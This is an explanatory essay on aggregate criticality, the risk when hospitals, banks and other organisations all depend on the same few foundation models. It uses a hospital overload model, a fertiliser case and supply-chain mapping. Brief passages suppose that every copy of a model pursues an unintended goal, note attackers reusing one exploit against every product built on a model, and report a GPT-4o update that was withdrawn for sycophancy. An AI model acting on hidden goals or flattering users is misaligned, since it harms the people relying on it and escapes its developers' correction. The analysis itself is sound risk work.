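# Aggregate criticality: when many organisations depend on the same few AI models

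## What foundation models, dependence and criticality mean

An AI model has aggregate criticality when so many organisations rely on it at the same time that its failure or misbehaviour would do grave harm, although no one organisation's reliance would be enough. For example, a hospital group, a bank and a tax office may each have good reasons to use the same model for modest work, without knowing about one another. Nuclear engineers, plant breeders, computer security researchers and insurers have worried about versions of this problem. It arose in AI once a small number of very large models began to underlie products in many different industries.

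### One model, many users

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Bommasani and colleagues rejected "general-purpose model" because it hid the fact that these models are unfinished. A foundation model is a common base on which other people build finished products. The best-known ones work with language, while others handle images, video, robot control or protein structure.

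A trained model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes how training sets them. The model passes each training example through layers of simple connected units. Each weight is the strength of one connection, and when the model makes mistakes, the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the model does better. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights, and later models are often larger.

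Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on as many computers as they can pay for. Two systems with the same weights run copies of one model, even if they look different to users. If a mistake comes from the weights, every copy is liable to make it.

A model is one component of an AI product. In the safety report's example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. Because a product can contain several models and thousands of products can use the same model, the number of products in a sector is a poor guide to how many models it relies on. A model's provider is the company that runs it and sells access to it, usually but not always the company that trained it.

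Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a developer can recover that money only if very many people use the model. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) pointed out this need for wide use when models were still much cheaper to develop. One model reaches many organisations by three main routes.

The simplest form of dependence is direct access. An employee types into the provider's chat window, or the organisation's own software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. If the model is closed-weight, the provider keeps the weights. When the provider changes the model, a customer's software can start to behave differently even though the customer's staff have not changed it.

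Organisations can also come to depend on a model through other firms' software. One company can build a customer-service chatbot on a second company's model and sell it to a third, whose managers may know only the chatbot vendor's name. Sometimes the model comes in through an upgrade to something people already use. By 2021 Google's search engine, which had some four billion users, was using a foundation model called BERT. Using several suppliers may not spread an organisation's risk, because the suppliers may build on the same model. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) observes that an insurer that changes vendor may keep exactly the same exposure for this reason.

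A model can also be adapted by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on a narrower set of examples, such as a large collection of X-ray images. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download them, fine-tune them and run the result on their own machines. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the result is strictly a new model, but it retains a great deal of the old one. Bommasani and colleagues warned that adapted models inherit the defects of their base. How much they inherit needs to be measured case by case. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* suggests comparing insurers' models again after each insurer has fine-tuned the shared base on its own claims, to see how much of the common error remains.

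### Dependence

An organisation depends on a model, rather than merely using it, if its work would suffer when the model failed, changed or disappeared, whether or not anyone there knows which model it is. A law firm that uses a chatbot to polish its letters would only be inconvenienced by losing it, but a call centre that has let most of its staff go and uses a model to answer the phones could not operate without it.

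Much of the difference is due to switching time, the time an organisation needs to move its work to another model or back to people. The law firm needs minutes, while the call centre might need months because it would have to hire and train staff. Slack is the amount of simultaneous failure that the rest of a sector or society can absorb. When one call centre closes, its rivals can take some of its calls if they are still working.

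### What makes a system critical

A system is critical, in the sense that matters for shared models, when its failure or misbehaviour would do severe harm before anyone could correct it. A fault does not make a system critical if it would ruin a company within a month but engineers can repair it the same day, or if it takes a year to repair but hardly anyone suffers in the meantime.

Electricity grids meet both conditions. At 12:32:57 on 28 April 2025, generators in southern Spain began to drop off the grid. Protective systems automatically cut off some customers to save the rest, but the whole Iberian electricity system collapsed at 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the first loss. These times come from the preliminary chronology published by ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators. No one could have assessed the situation in 27 seconds. Operators finished restoring the transmission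 grid in Portugal at 00:22 the next morning, roughly twelve hours after the collapse, and in Spain at around 04:00, more than fifteen hours after it. A hospital with its own generator had some slack during the outage, unlike a shop without one.

A system usually becomes critical in one of three familiar ways.

Someone with the power to do so may formally give decisions to an AI system. In January 2026 Utah allowed the health company Doctronic to renew routine prescriptions with an AI system, the first state-approved programme of its kind in the United States, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). State officials first had to waive the rules that keep AI programs from handling prescriptions, as the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The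 system's authority is limited in the first phase because doctors still review its work. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that they agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew over the first five months. Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026) lists further pilots in the state from Legion, Nolla and August AI. Authority of this kind is easy to find because there is a waiver, a date and an office that can end the arrangement.

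Reliance in practice leaves no such record. People start using a system because it helps, their habits and staffing adjust, and eventually the work no longer gets done without it. The research group METR (2026) saw signs of this when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers. In its new experiment, begun in August 2025, the number of developers who declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI rose sharply, and METR judged the resulting data unreliable. This suggests growing reliance but does not measure its depth, since developers who do not want to work without AI may still be able to. An organisation may also believe that it is safe because a person can always overrule the machine. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, rejects that inference because people have to design, practise and maintain human control, and a right to override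 on paper is no evidence that they have done so.

The remaining way is access to machinery and accounts. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a memory or the controls of a computer, so that it can carry out a task of many steps with little supervision. Businesses increasingly let agents move money and authorise transactions, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how insurers might cover such systems. An agent that holds the password to a payment account can empty the account, even if its job is only to file receipts. Likewise, an agent with access to a valve can open it, whatever its assigned job. *SoK* therefore recommends that operators of infrastructure limit an AI system's authority and keep its actions reversible wherever a mistake could be dangerous.

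An auditor could in principle find any of the three by examining one organisation closely. The further claim is that reliance can also become critical in aggregate, so that an auditor could inspect every organisation in turn, find nothing alarming, and still miss a critical system. Each organisation gives the model a limited task and could cope with losing it if everyone else were still working normally. But because they share the model, they may all lose it, or all receive its errors, on the same day, and the competitors, contractors and public services that would have filled the gap would be affected too. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on British financial regulation, describes concentration as individually reasonable decisions adding up to a collective vulnerability that no firm can see from its own position or remove with its own controls. Trout and colleagues put the share of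 deployments that rely on just three providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) at over 80%. Each provider runs several models, so this figure shows the concentration that makes aggregate criticality possible but does not by itself show that any one model is critical. For a model to be critical, the joint failure has to exceed the available slack and last longer than users take to switch.

### Failing together

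Engineers call the event at the centre of this claim a common-cause failure. Fraunhofer's *Common Cause Failure* reproduces the definition used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in which a single event or cause makes two or more systems, structures or components fail. Some standards define "common-mode failure" separately, but many people use the two terms interchangeably. The textbook example is a safety system with a backup. If a main pump and its backup each fail on one day in a hundred, independently, both will be out on one day in ten thousand. But if they are in the same basement, one flood can stop both, so the backup adds much less protection than that calculation suggests. The nuclear industry has the same concern about software, and the IAEA noted that demonstrating the absence of common-cause failure in computer-based safety systems was still under discussion.

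The Iberian blackout was mostly a cascade, in which one failure causes the next. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* summarises the expert panel's findings, which describe many interacting factors and generators disconnecting one after another as the voltage rose. In a common-cause failure, a single event directly affects several systems, even if they have no contact with each other. A shared model could start either kind of failure, but the hospital, the bank and the tax office have only the model in common, so the main concern for them is common-cause failure. Their mistakes would be correlated errors, which coincide more often than they would if the systems erred independently.

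A monoculture is a population of users that all rely on the same system and so share its weaknesses. The word comes from farming, where one pest or disease can destroy the whole harvest of a single crop but only part of a mixed one. The comparison has limits. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse even when nothing comparable to a pest strikes. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, found several of the standard objections to sharing an algorithm unconvincing and warned against settling the matter by a quick analogy with crops.

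A shared model can hurt all its users at once in five ways.

1. It goes down: a fault at the provider, or at the cloud company whose computers the provider rents, stops the service for every customer in the same minute.
2. It is gone for good: the provider retires the model, or a regulator orders it off the market, and all its users have to find a replacement at the same time.
3. It makes the same mistake everywhere: a defect in the weights, or a bad update, puts the same wrong answer into the work of organisations that have never heard of each other.
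4. An attacker exploits one flaw everywhere: a trick that defeats the model in one company's product can be repeated against others that use it.
5. Its copies pursue the same unwanted goal: if training has left the model with an aim that its developers did not intend, every copy has that aim and may act on it wherever it has been put to work.

The failures that can affect an organisation depend partly on how it gets the model. An organisation that runs downloaded weights on its own machines is not affected by an outage at the provider, and no one can recall the weights once they are released. It still has the model's defects, security flaws and any unwanted goals, and it has to install a corrected version itself, whereas a provider can correct a closed model for all its customers at once. The same error can also do different amounts of damage in different organisations. Two insurers that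 use the same faulty prediction from a shared model may have different losses, because they cover different risks and use the prediction in different calculations.

The five also differ in how soon anyone notices, which affects whether a system is critical because nobody can correct a failure they have not seen. Customers notice an outage within minutes. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then withdrew the change a week later after many users found the model so sycophantic that it reinforced people's delusions. Users could see that error because it was in the model's manner, which showed in every conversation. If a model slightly underestimates flood damage, the insurers who share it may not notice until the claims come in.

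## How many separate uses can add up to one critical system

The argument that many modest uses can make one model critical has four premises.

1. Many organisations use the same model for work that matters.
2. Some failures of the model affect all of these organisations at the same time.
3. The organisations cannot move the work to another model, or back to people, before serious harm begins.
4. The sector has enough slack to absorb the failure of one organisation, but not the failure of all of them.

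A model that meets all four has aggregate criticality.

Many separate uses make a model critical only if the same failure would affect many customers at once and take a long time to correct. Suppose a provider's outages affect every customer at once but end within the hour, while a hidden error in its model takes months to find but affects only the few customers who ask one kind of question. Neither failure makes the model critical, and an analyst who combines the reach of the outages with the duration of the error would be describing a failure that does not happen.

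### Earlier versions of the argument

Engineers have made the same argument about satellite navigation. The United States built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its military and later opened it to civilians. Ambulance services, phone networks, shipping companies and stock traders then adopted the signal separately, some of them for its precise time rather than for position. Martyn Thomas, who chaired a British study of the subject, wrote in the foreword to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Global Navigation Space Systems* (2011) that "a surprising number of different systems already have GPS as a shared dependency". Losing the signal could therefore stop many services that people probably expect to be independent. In the Ingenia magazine article *Global Navigation Satellite Systems*, Thomas called the result an "accidental system" with a single point of failure, and added that nobody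 oversees the growing range of services that depend on it. London Economics (2023) still found critical sectors in the UK depending on satellite navigation "in many cases without their explicit knowledge".

Writers on AI have made similar arguments. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) uses the term "single-model systemic risks" for cases where critical infrastructure adopts one model so widely that "a single point of failure can lead to widespread, synchronized disruption". *The AI Resilience Gap*, on British finance, describes a shared failure reaching every firm at once, "in a way that resembles a monoculture more than a diversified market". *AI in Government* (2025), a post by prue on the forum LessWrong, imagines government systems for economic analysis, intelligence and infrastructure "simultaneously succumbing to similar errors".

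These versions all stress that the failures would happen together. Whether the joint failures would exceed a sector's slack depends on numbers.

### One hundred hospitals

Suppose a region has 100 hospitals of equal size. Each uses an AI tool to sort arriving patients by urgency, and each tool fails on one day in a hundred. A hospital is impaired when its tool fails, because its staff have to sort patients by hand and can treat far fewer of them. The other hospitals can take the remaining patients if no more than 20 hospitals are impaired on the same day. If more are impaired, some patients go without care. Nobody can replace a failed tool before the next day.

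Suppose first that every hospital has its own tool and that the tools fail independently. On average, one tool fails per day. The chance that exactly *k* fail on a given day is the number of ways to pick *k* hospitals out of 100, multiplied by 0.01 to the power *k* and by 0.99 to the power 100 − *k*. Adding up the cases from 21 to 100 gives a chance of about 10⁻²¹ that more than 20 fail on the same day. Daily records going back to the beginning of the universe would almost certainly include no such day.

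Now suppose that all 100 hospitals buy the same tool. It still fails on one day in a hundred, so each hospital's own risk is unchanged. But on that day all 100 are impaired at once, 80 more than the region can absorb.

With three equal suppliers, overloads are more frequent but much smaller. Each supplier serves 33 or 34 hospitals, more than the region can absorb, so any single failure causes an overload, and some supplier fails on about 3% of days. With five equal suppliers, each serves 20 hospitals, which the region can just absorb. An overload then requires two suppliers to fail on the same day, which happens on about 0.1% of days.

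| How the hospitals get their tools | Chance of an overload on a given day | Impaired hospitals on a typical overload day | Hospital-days beyond capacity, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate tools | about 10⁻²¹ | 21 | effectively none |
| One shared tool | 1% | 100 | 292 |
| Three equal suppliers | 3% | 33 or 34 | 148 |
| One supplier for 30 hospitals, separate tools for the other 70 | 1% | about 31 | 39 |
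| Five equal suppliers | 0.1% | 40 | 7 |

In every row, tools fail for an average of 365 hospital-days a year, and the rows differ only in how the failures cluster. The damage depends mainly on whether one supplier's share of the hospitals exceeds the region's spare capacity. Moving from one supplier to three halves the hospital-days beyond capacity. Moving to five nearly eliminates them, because each supplier then serves a fifth of the hospitals, which is exactly what the region can spare.

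The region's spare capacity also changes over time. If a flu outbreak cuts it from 20 hospitals to 15, a failure at any one of the five suppliers can cause an overload, and the chance of an overload on a given day rises from 0.1% to about 5% during the outbreak. A supplier can therefore become critical in winter even though its share has not changed.

The example assumes that separate tools and separate suppliers fail independently. The figure of 10⁻²¹ is useless as a forecast for real hospitals, because a power cut that stopped every tool once in thirty years would make an overload far more likely than that. Researchers have to measure how often different AI models fail together.

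A real event on 19 July 2024 resembled the row with three suppliers. CrowdStrike, a computer security company, sent a faulty update to millions of Windows computers at once. The computers crashed, and technicians had to repair each one by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues probed hospital networks from outside and, in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), reported disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34%. They judged that 239 of the 1,098 disrupted services were directly related to patient care, but they could not tell whether staff had worked around the loss. Most hospital services were back within six hours, but about 8% were out for more than 48 hours.

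Slack is harder to observe, but a ransomware attack in San Diego County in May 2021, which locked hospital computers to extort payment, gives some idea of it. For four weeks it disrupted four hospitals that together handled about a quarter of the region's acute inpatient discharges. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) compared two nearby emergency departments, whose own computers were unaffected, before and during the attack. Ambulance arrivals rose by 35%, the median wait for a treatment room went from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left before a clinician had seen them went from 158 to 360. Patients with suspected strokes, however, did not wait longer for a brain scan. The disruption made care worse by degrees, whereas the invented region copes perfectly until the twenty-first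 hospital fails. An estimate of slack in practice should therefore include how much worse care gets with each further failure.

### When the best model should not be everyone's model

The harm from shared errors can also grow smoothly, with no fixed capacity to exceed. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (Belgaid, 2026) studies models that tell farmers how much nitrogen, phosphate and potash to spread. A wrong dose on one farm mostly affects that farm, but if thousands of farms spread too much in the same season, they may also disturb the fertiliser market or damage the environment.

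Belgaid splits a model's error into a part that all its users share and a part specific to each farm. The farm-specific errors largely cancel out over thousands of farms, but the shared error does not, because it pushes every user in the same direction. The extra loss to society grows with the square of the total error.

The question is when society would do better if some farms used a less accurate model. Let *r*₁ be the expected error of the best model and *r*₂ that of the runner-up. Let *ρ* be the fraction of the error that users share, and *λ* the weight of the collective cost relative to the farms' own losses. Start with every farm on the best model and move a small share *x* of them to the runner-up. Their advice gets worse, which costs *x*(*r*₂ − *r*₁)/2. The best model's shared error now affects fewer farms, which saves about *λρr*₁*x*. With a large number of farms, the move is worthwhile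 if

*λ* > (*r*₂ − *r*₁) / (2*ρr*₁).

Below that threshold, even society as a whole is better off if everyone uses the best model. The threshold is low when the runner-up is nearly as good. Setting *ρ* to a quarter, Belgaid calculated a threshold of 0.35 for silage maize, where the runner-up's error was about 17% larger than the best model's. For irrigated wheat, the runner-up's error was more than twice as large, and the threshold was 2.34.

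Belgaid then set *λ* to 20 and allowed the farms' average error to rise by at most 10%. Spreading farms over up to three models reduced the modelled loss by between 11% and 42% in five Moroccan cereal systems. Belgaid assumed the values of both *ρ* and *λ*, so these percentages do not measure any real benefit to Moroccan farming. The accuracy scores also measure how well each model reproduces an existing advisory service's recommendations, rather than how crops respond. The derivation is more useful than the numbers because it identifies what an analyst would have to measure, including how far different models' errors coincide. When Belgaid assumed a correlation of 0.5 between those errors, the reduction in loss fell to between 1% and 16%, and at 0.95 it almost disappeared.

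### Whether sharing is a separate route to criticality

Formal authority, growing reliance and access to machinery can each make a system critical within a single organisation. We can test whether sharing adds anything by holding these fixed in two imaginary regions like the one above. In both, hospitals use their tools for the same task, doctors have the same right to overrule them, the tools fail equally often, and staff follow the same procedure when they do. Each hospital in the northern region has its own tool, while all the hospitals in the southern region share one. An inspector's report on any one hospital would be the same in either region. Yet the southern region is overwhelmed on three or four days a year and the northern region never is, and sharing must be responsible because nothing else differs.

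Both regions total 365 impaired hospital-days a year, but they differ in how many hospitals are impaired on the same day. Adding up reliance in practice across individual hospitals does not capture that difference.

A better form of the reply defines a hospital's reliance as how badly its patients would fare if the tool failed. Reliance is then greater in the south, where there is nowhere to send them, so the test did not hold reliance fixed, and aggregate criticality is a kind of reliance. This is a reasonable definition, but it means a hospital cannot know how much it relies on its own tool without knowing which tools its neighbours use. It seems more useful to define reliance by what an organisation can find out about itself, namely what it uses the tool for and how it would manage without it, and to treat sharing as a separate fact. Sharing still has no effect without reliance. If all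 100 hospitals used the tool only to write their newsletters, they could lose it on the same day without anyone being hurt.

Aggregate criticality differs from market concentration, although concentration often causes it. Economists commonly measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares and equals 1 for a monopoly. Five equal suppliers score 0.2. A market in which one supplier serves 30 hospitals and 70 others each use a separate tool scores about 0.1. The second market is half as concentrated, but its region is overloaded about ten times as often, because one supplier's share exceeds the slack. In Belgaid's model, the index measures collective risk correctly only when all the AI models are equally accurate and their shared errors are independent.

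Company boundaries are a poor guide to which systems will fail together. If a court split a provider into two companies and each kept a copy of the same weights, market shares would fall, but both companies' customers would still be exposed to the same defects. Models from different companies can also behave alike. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated with each other than two weaker models from the same company. A very concentrated market may not be dangerous if customers can switch providers within minutes.

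Finally, the argument does not depend on AI being special. All of this is equally true of electricity, and we can conclude that hospitals need generators without showing that electricity is unique. A model that meets the four premises calls for similar precautions.

The comparison with electricity is imperfect, because every hospital manager knows that the hospital uses electricity, and a power cut is obvious at once. GPS is a closer match, because organisations may not know they depend on it and it can fail without stopping. When the British Ministry of Defence and the lighthouse authority Trinity House tested jamming, Thomas reports, some receivers shut down, while others showed plausible but wrong positions. An AI model can be wrong in many more ways than a navigation signal because it does many more kinds of work, and if it runs as an agent, it can also act on its mistakes.

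GPS also shows that backups can disappear when a shared service works well. The Royal Academy of Engineering found that alternatives to satellite navigation were "often absent, inadequately exercised or inadequately maintained", and the United States had by then closed its older network of ground-based radio beacons. Thomas argued that a backup has to fail independently of what it replaces. Another country's satellites would not meet this requirement, because a jammer or a solar storm could disable both systems. Likewise, a second AI model is a good backup only to the extent that it does not share the first one's faults, and only if users can switch to it in time.

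### Why no single organisation prevents it

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than the person whose decision causes it. In the southern region, where all 100 hospitals share one tool, a hospital that switches tools pays the whole cost of switching and may have to accept a less accurate product. On the next bad day 99 hospitals are impaired instead of 100, so the overload falls from 80 hospitals to 79. Eighty hospitals would have to leave before the overloads stopped. The hospital that left is still working and receives its neighbours' patients, as the two emergency departments in San Diego did. Even a public-spirited manager who understood all this would have little reason to go first, and most managers would not know which tools the other hospitals used.

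Banks face a similar problem. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), a survey, describes financial networks as "full of externalities". Rules intended to make each bank's portfolio safer can push banks towards similar assets, so that a rare shock, such as a government defaulting on its debt, hits many of them together. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) named this conflict between the safety of each bank and the safety of the system. The survey also notes that regulators have more reason to rescue banks when many fail at once, which gives banks less reason to differ. Managers choosing AI systems may have a similar incentive, since they can expect less blame if their system fails on the same day as everyone else's than if an unusual choice fails alone.

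But competition can also give firms a reason to use different systems from their rivals. Hedden and Raghavan point out that when all of a firm's rivals use one hiring algorithm, the firm can gain by finding good candidates whom the algorithm overlooks. An airline that keeps flying while its rivals' computers are down will also gain passengers. But the hiring firm can profit every time it fills a job, while the airline has to pay for a separate system all year to profit on perhaps one day. The incentive to use a different system therefore weakens as shared failures become rarer.

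A mathematical result seems to show that the externality cannot be very large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) studies firms that hire one after another in random order, each choosing which source of rankings to consult. Some sources are private and others are available to several firms. When each firm looks after its own interests, the total value of the people hired is always at least half of what it would be under the best possible assignment of sources, provided that every source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one.

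The proof starts with the people whom firms would hire under the best assignment. When firms choose in their own interest, firms earlier in the order will already have hired some of these people. If those people account for at least half of the best total value, the self-interested firms have secured at least half by hiring them. Otherwise, more than half of the value is still available when each firm's turn comes. The firms could expect at least that much between them if each switched to its source under the best assignment, so if no firm wants to switch, they must already be doing at least as well.

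This limits the externality in hiring, but it is less reassuring for hospitals, because a guarantee about the total can be met despite a disaster on particular days. A region that lost all hospital care on four days a year would still provide about 99% of the year's care, far more than half.

Hiring also has a natural safeguard that hospitals lack. Hedden and Raghavan explain that two firms with the same ranking cannot both hire the top candidate, so the second takes the next person on the list, and a shared algorithm leaves no more people without jobs than separate ones would. When hospitals share a tool, its failure at one does not keep it working at another. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work because its structure is different.

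An institution responsible for the whole region, such as a health ministry, bears the full consequences of an overload, so unlike any single hospital, it has a motive to prevent one. It can do so only if it knows which hospitals share a tool.

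## Finding out who depends on the same model

To learn whether its hospitals depend on the same AI model, a health ministry would have to ask each hospital which AI tools it uses, then ask the vendors which models run inside them. A useful map has one row for each task that an organisation gives to AI and one column for each layer the task depends on. The rows are tasks because one organisation can use several models. This is what the map might look like for emergency care in an imaginary city.

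| Organisation and task | Product | Model inside | Provider | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, sorting patients by urgency | The provider's own chat service | Model A | Provider 1 | Cloud X |
| Ambulance service, ranking calls | A vendor's dispatch software | Model A | Provider 1 | Cloud X |
| Clinics, sorting patients | An open-weight model they downloaded | Model B, trained on Model A's answers | None | The clinics' own computers |
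| Telephone helpline, advising callers | A vendor's chatbot | Model C | Provider 2 | Cloud X |

The four products here have different brands, but a defect in Model A would affect the hospital and the ambulance service, and possibly the clinics, whose model was trained on Model A's answers. An outage at Cloud X would stop everyone except the clinics. Which organisations fail together depends on what has failed, so an analyst needs every column of the table. Hardly anyone can complete such a table for a real sector, and each kind of evidence helps with only part of it.

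### Direct customers

Official surveys are the best evidence of how common AI is. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) gives the latest US Census Bureau figure as 25.0% of establishments using AI, with more than 60% in computing and publishing. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. In Europe, 20.0% of businesses used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's open data portal.

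Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that the Bureau asks whether a business used AI in any of its functions during the last two weeks. Before November 2025 it asked only about producing goods or services, so older figures are not comparable. On 19 October 2026 it replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" to comply with an executive order, and the 25.0% probably includes answers to the new wording. The survey counts a shop that asked a chatbot for one slogan the same as an ambulance service that ranks every call with a model, and it doesn't ask whose model a business used.

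The share of firms using AI understates the share of people who work at such firms, because larger firms are more likely to use it. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7% used AI in the surveys up to early October 2026, compared with 23.3% of firms with one to four, by Willison's calculation from the Bureau's data. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that those firms accounted for 32% of employment. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares that 18% with the roughly 41% of individuals who said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Some of these people may be using tools that their employers don't know about or don't report.

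Surveys of executives produce much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Counting all 69% as dependent would greatly overstate dependence, because much of this use could end tomorrow without stopping any work.

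There is no reliable figure for each provider's share of business use across a whole economy. The nearest thing comes from Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards and can see which AI companies its customers pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026), reports that 56.8% of these customers paid for AI in October 2026. It found that 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI. These are not market shares, because a business can pay several providers. Ramp's customers are also more than twice as likely to pay for AI as American establishments in general are to use it. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, in *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), adds that the data leave out free tools and AI features inside other software.

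The overlap between the two largest providers is still worth investigating. If 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid any provider, then at least 28.6% paid both, which is about half of those that paid for AI. These businesses may lack a backup, because they may use one provider to write code and the other to answer customers, so that each task depends on a single model. Payment data can't show whether they divide tasks this way.

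Company filings are more reliable than marketing figures because investors can sue over false statements in them. They are most informative about a provider's own suppliers. A recent example is Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document that an American company files before it sells shares to the public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts the company's multibillion-dollar commitments to cloud companies with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. Customers who are free to leave may still be unable to manage without the service, as in the case of a call centre that has let its staff go.

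Filings contain much less information about customers. American accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name that customer. A provider with 100,000 customers, all below that threshold, has nothing to disclose under this rule, even though aggregate criticality can arise in this situation.

### Customers of the software

When an organisation buys software that calls a model, the natural place to look for that dependence is its supplier register, which lists the outside companies it relies on and what they do for it. Some regulators require firms to keep one. A good register is better evidence of dependence than a survey because it links each supplier to a task and often records how important the task is. But it usually names the company that signed the contract, so in the imaginary city, the ambulance service's register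 would list the dispatch vendor and might never mention Model A or Provider 1.

Real supply chains are just as hard to see from the customer's end. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. According to one entry, IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger model. A client that lists only IBM in its register has missed OpenAI, which it may depend on for some requests but not others. According to another entry, ByteDance, TikTok's owner, has access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft.

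Cen and colleagues checked 50 relationships by hand and confirmed every detail of 45. They could no longer check the sources for four of the other five. Coverage is a bigger problem than accuracy. About 80% of the relationships that the dataset records for a given month appear in only one document, private deals do not appear, and the searches were in English and started from 36 model developers. The dataset can therefore provide good evidence that two companies deal with each other, but little evidence that they don't. It is best used to decide which vendors to question.

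Usage records could show which organisations depend on the same model, but no single party holds all of them. The provider can see that a dispatch vendor sends it a million requests a month, but may not know which ambulance services use the vendor's software. The vendor knows its customers, but may not know what happens to them when its software goes down. Someone with the authority to request records from both would have to combine them. The vendor should also have to report when it changes models, because a register can become wrong within months without any change to the contract.

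### Adapted and distilled copies

Open-weight models are harder to trace because whoever adapts one can rename it, so applications that seem to use different models may depend on the same original. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) examined 3,859 applications that used 2,975 models between them, and 2,059 of those models appeared in only one application. The researchers also followed the chains of fine-tuning on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found that 98,436 of 109,211 models (90.1%) came from 161 original ones.

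These numbers come from a catalogue, where a model that nobody runs counts as much as one that a thousand companies run. They do show that model names are a poor guide to independence, but not how many of the original model's mistakes remain after the changes.

Distillation leaves even less of a trace. A developer trains a new model to imitate an existing model's answers. The two may share no weights, so comparing their files may reveal nothing. Developers also use other models less directly, for example to write or select part of the training data. Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Model Maps*, traced these connections for 15 families of models by reading their developers' technical reports. They recorded 2,778 dependencies, some of them nine steps removed from the finished model.

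Fourteen of the 15 families relied on closed models somewhere in their ancestry, including families whose own weights are open. The developers of OLMo 3 avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of the licence, but part of their training data came from a collection that included questions from a second collection, and Llama 3.1 had rewritten those questions. Errors can pass between models in this way. Anthropic found that an early version of Claude 4 repeated falsehoods that Claude 3 had generated, because Claude 3's text had accidentally entered the training data.

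How much is known about a model's ancestry depends heavily on how much its developer publishes. Hong and colleagues found 681 models, datasets and other sources behind OLMo 3 but only 38 behind GPT-4, whose developer published far less about its training. Fourteen of the 15 families had ancestors that the reports didn't name. Some of the recorded dependencies are slight, such as a test that developers used only to score the finished model. An analyst can use ancestry to choose which pairs of models to suspect of making the same mistakes, but has to test them on the same questions to find out whether they do.

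### Clouds, chips and network services

Rival providers may rent computers from the same cloud company. Cen and colleagues recorded that OpenAI serves its models through Google Cloud, among other clouds, and found supply relationships between Google and Anthropic in 34 separate months. An organisation that switched from OpenAI to Anthropic, or from either to Google's own models, might therefore still depend partly on Google. There is no reliable public figure for how much of each provider's service would stop if a given cloud failed.

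Below the cloud providers are the chipmakers. In the dataset's computing and hardware layer, Nvidia had ties to 165 organisations outside its own cluster of close partners, while AMD, the next highest, had 48. But losing a chipmaker would affect customers much more slowly than losing a cloud provider. If Nvidia stopped shipping tomorrow, the chips already in data centres would keep running, and customers would feel the loss gradually as demand grew and old chips wore out. The chip layer matters most to an analyst worried about a shortage lasting months, or about a design flaw in a chip that every cloud provider has bought.

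Network services are easy to forget because they have nothing to do with AI. Reaching a model may depend on one company that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and another that filters out hostile traffic. If two AI providers use the same filtering company, a fault there can cut off both. Outsiders can often find such companies in public internet records, much as Tully and colleagues probed hospital networks from outside. These records show which companies a provider relies on, but not whether it has a backup ready.

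### Measuring concentration at each layer

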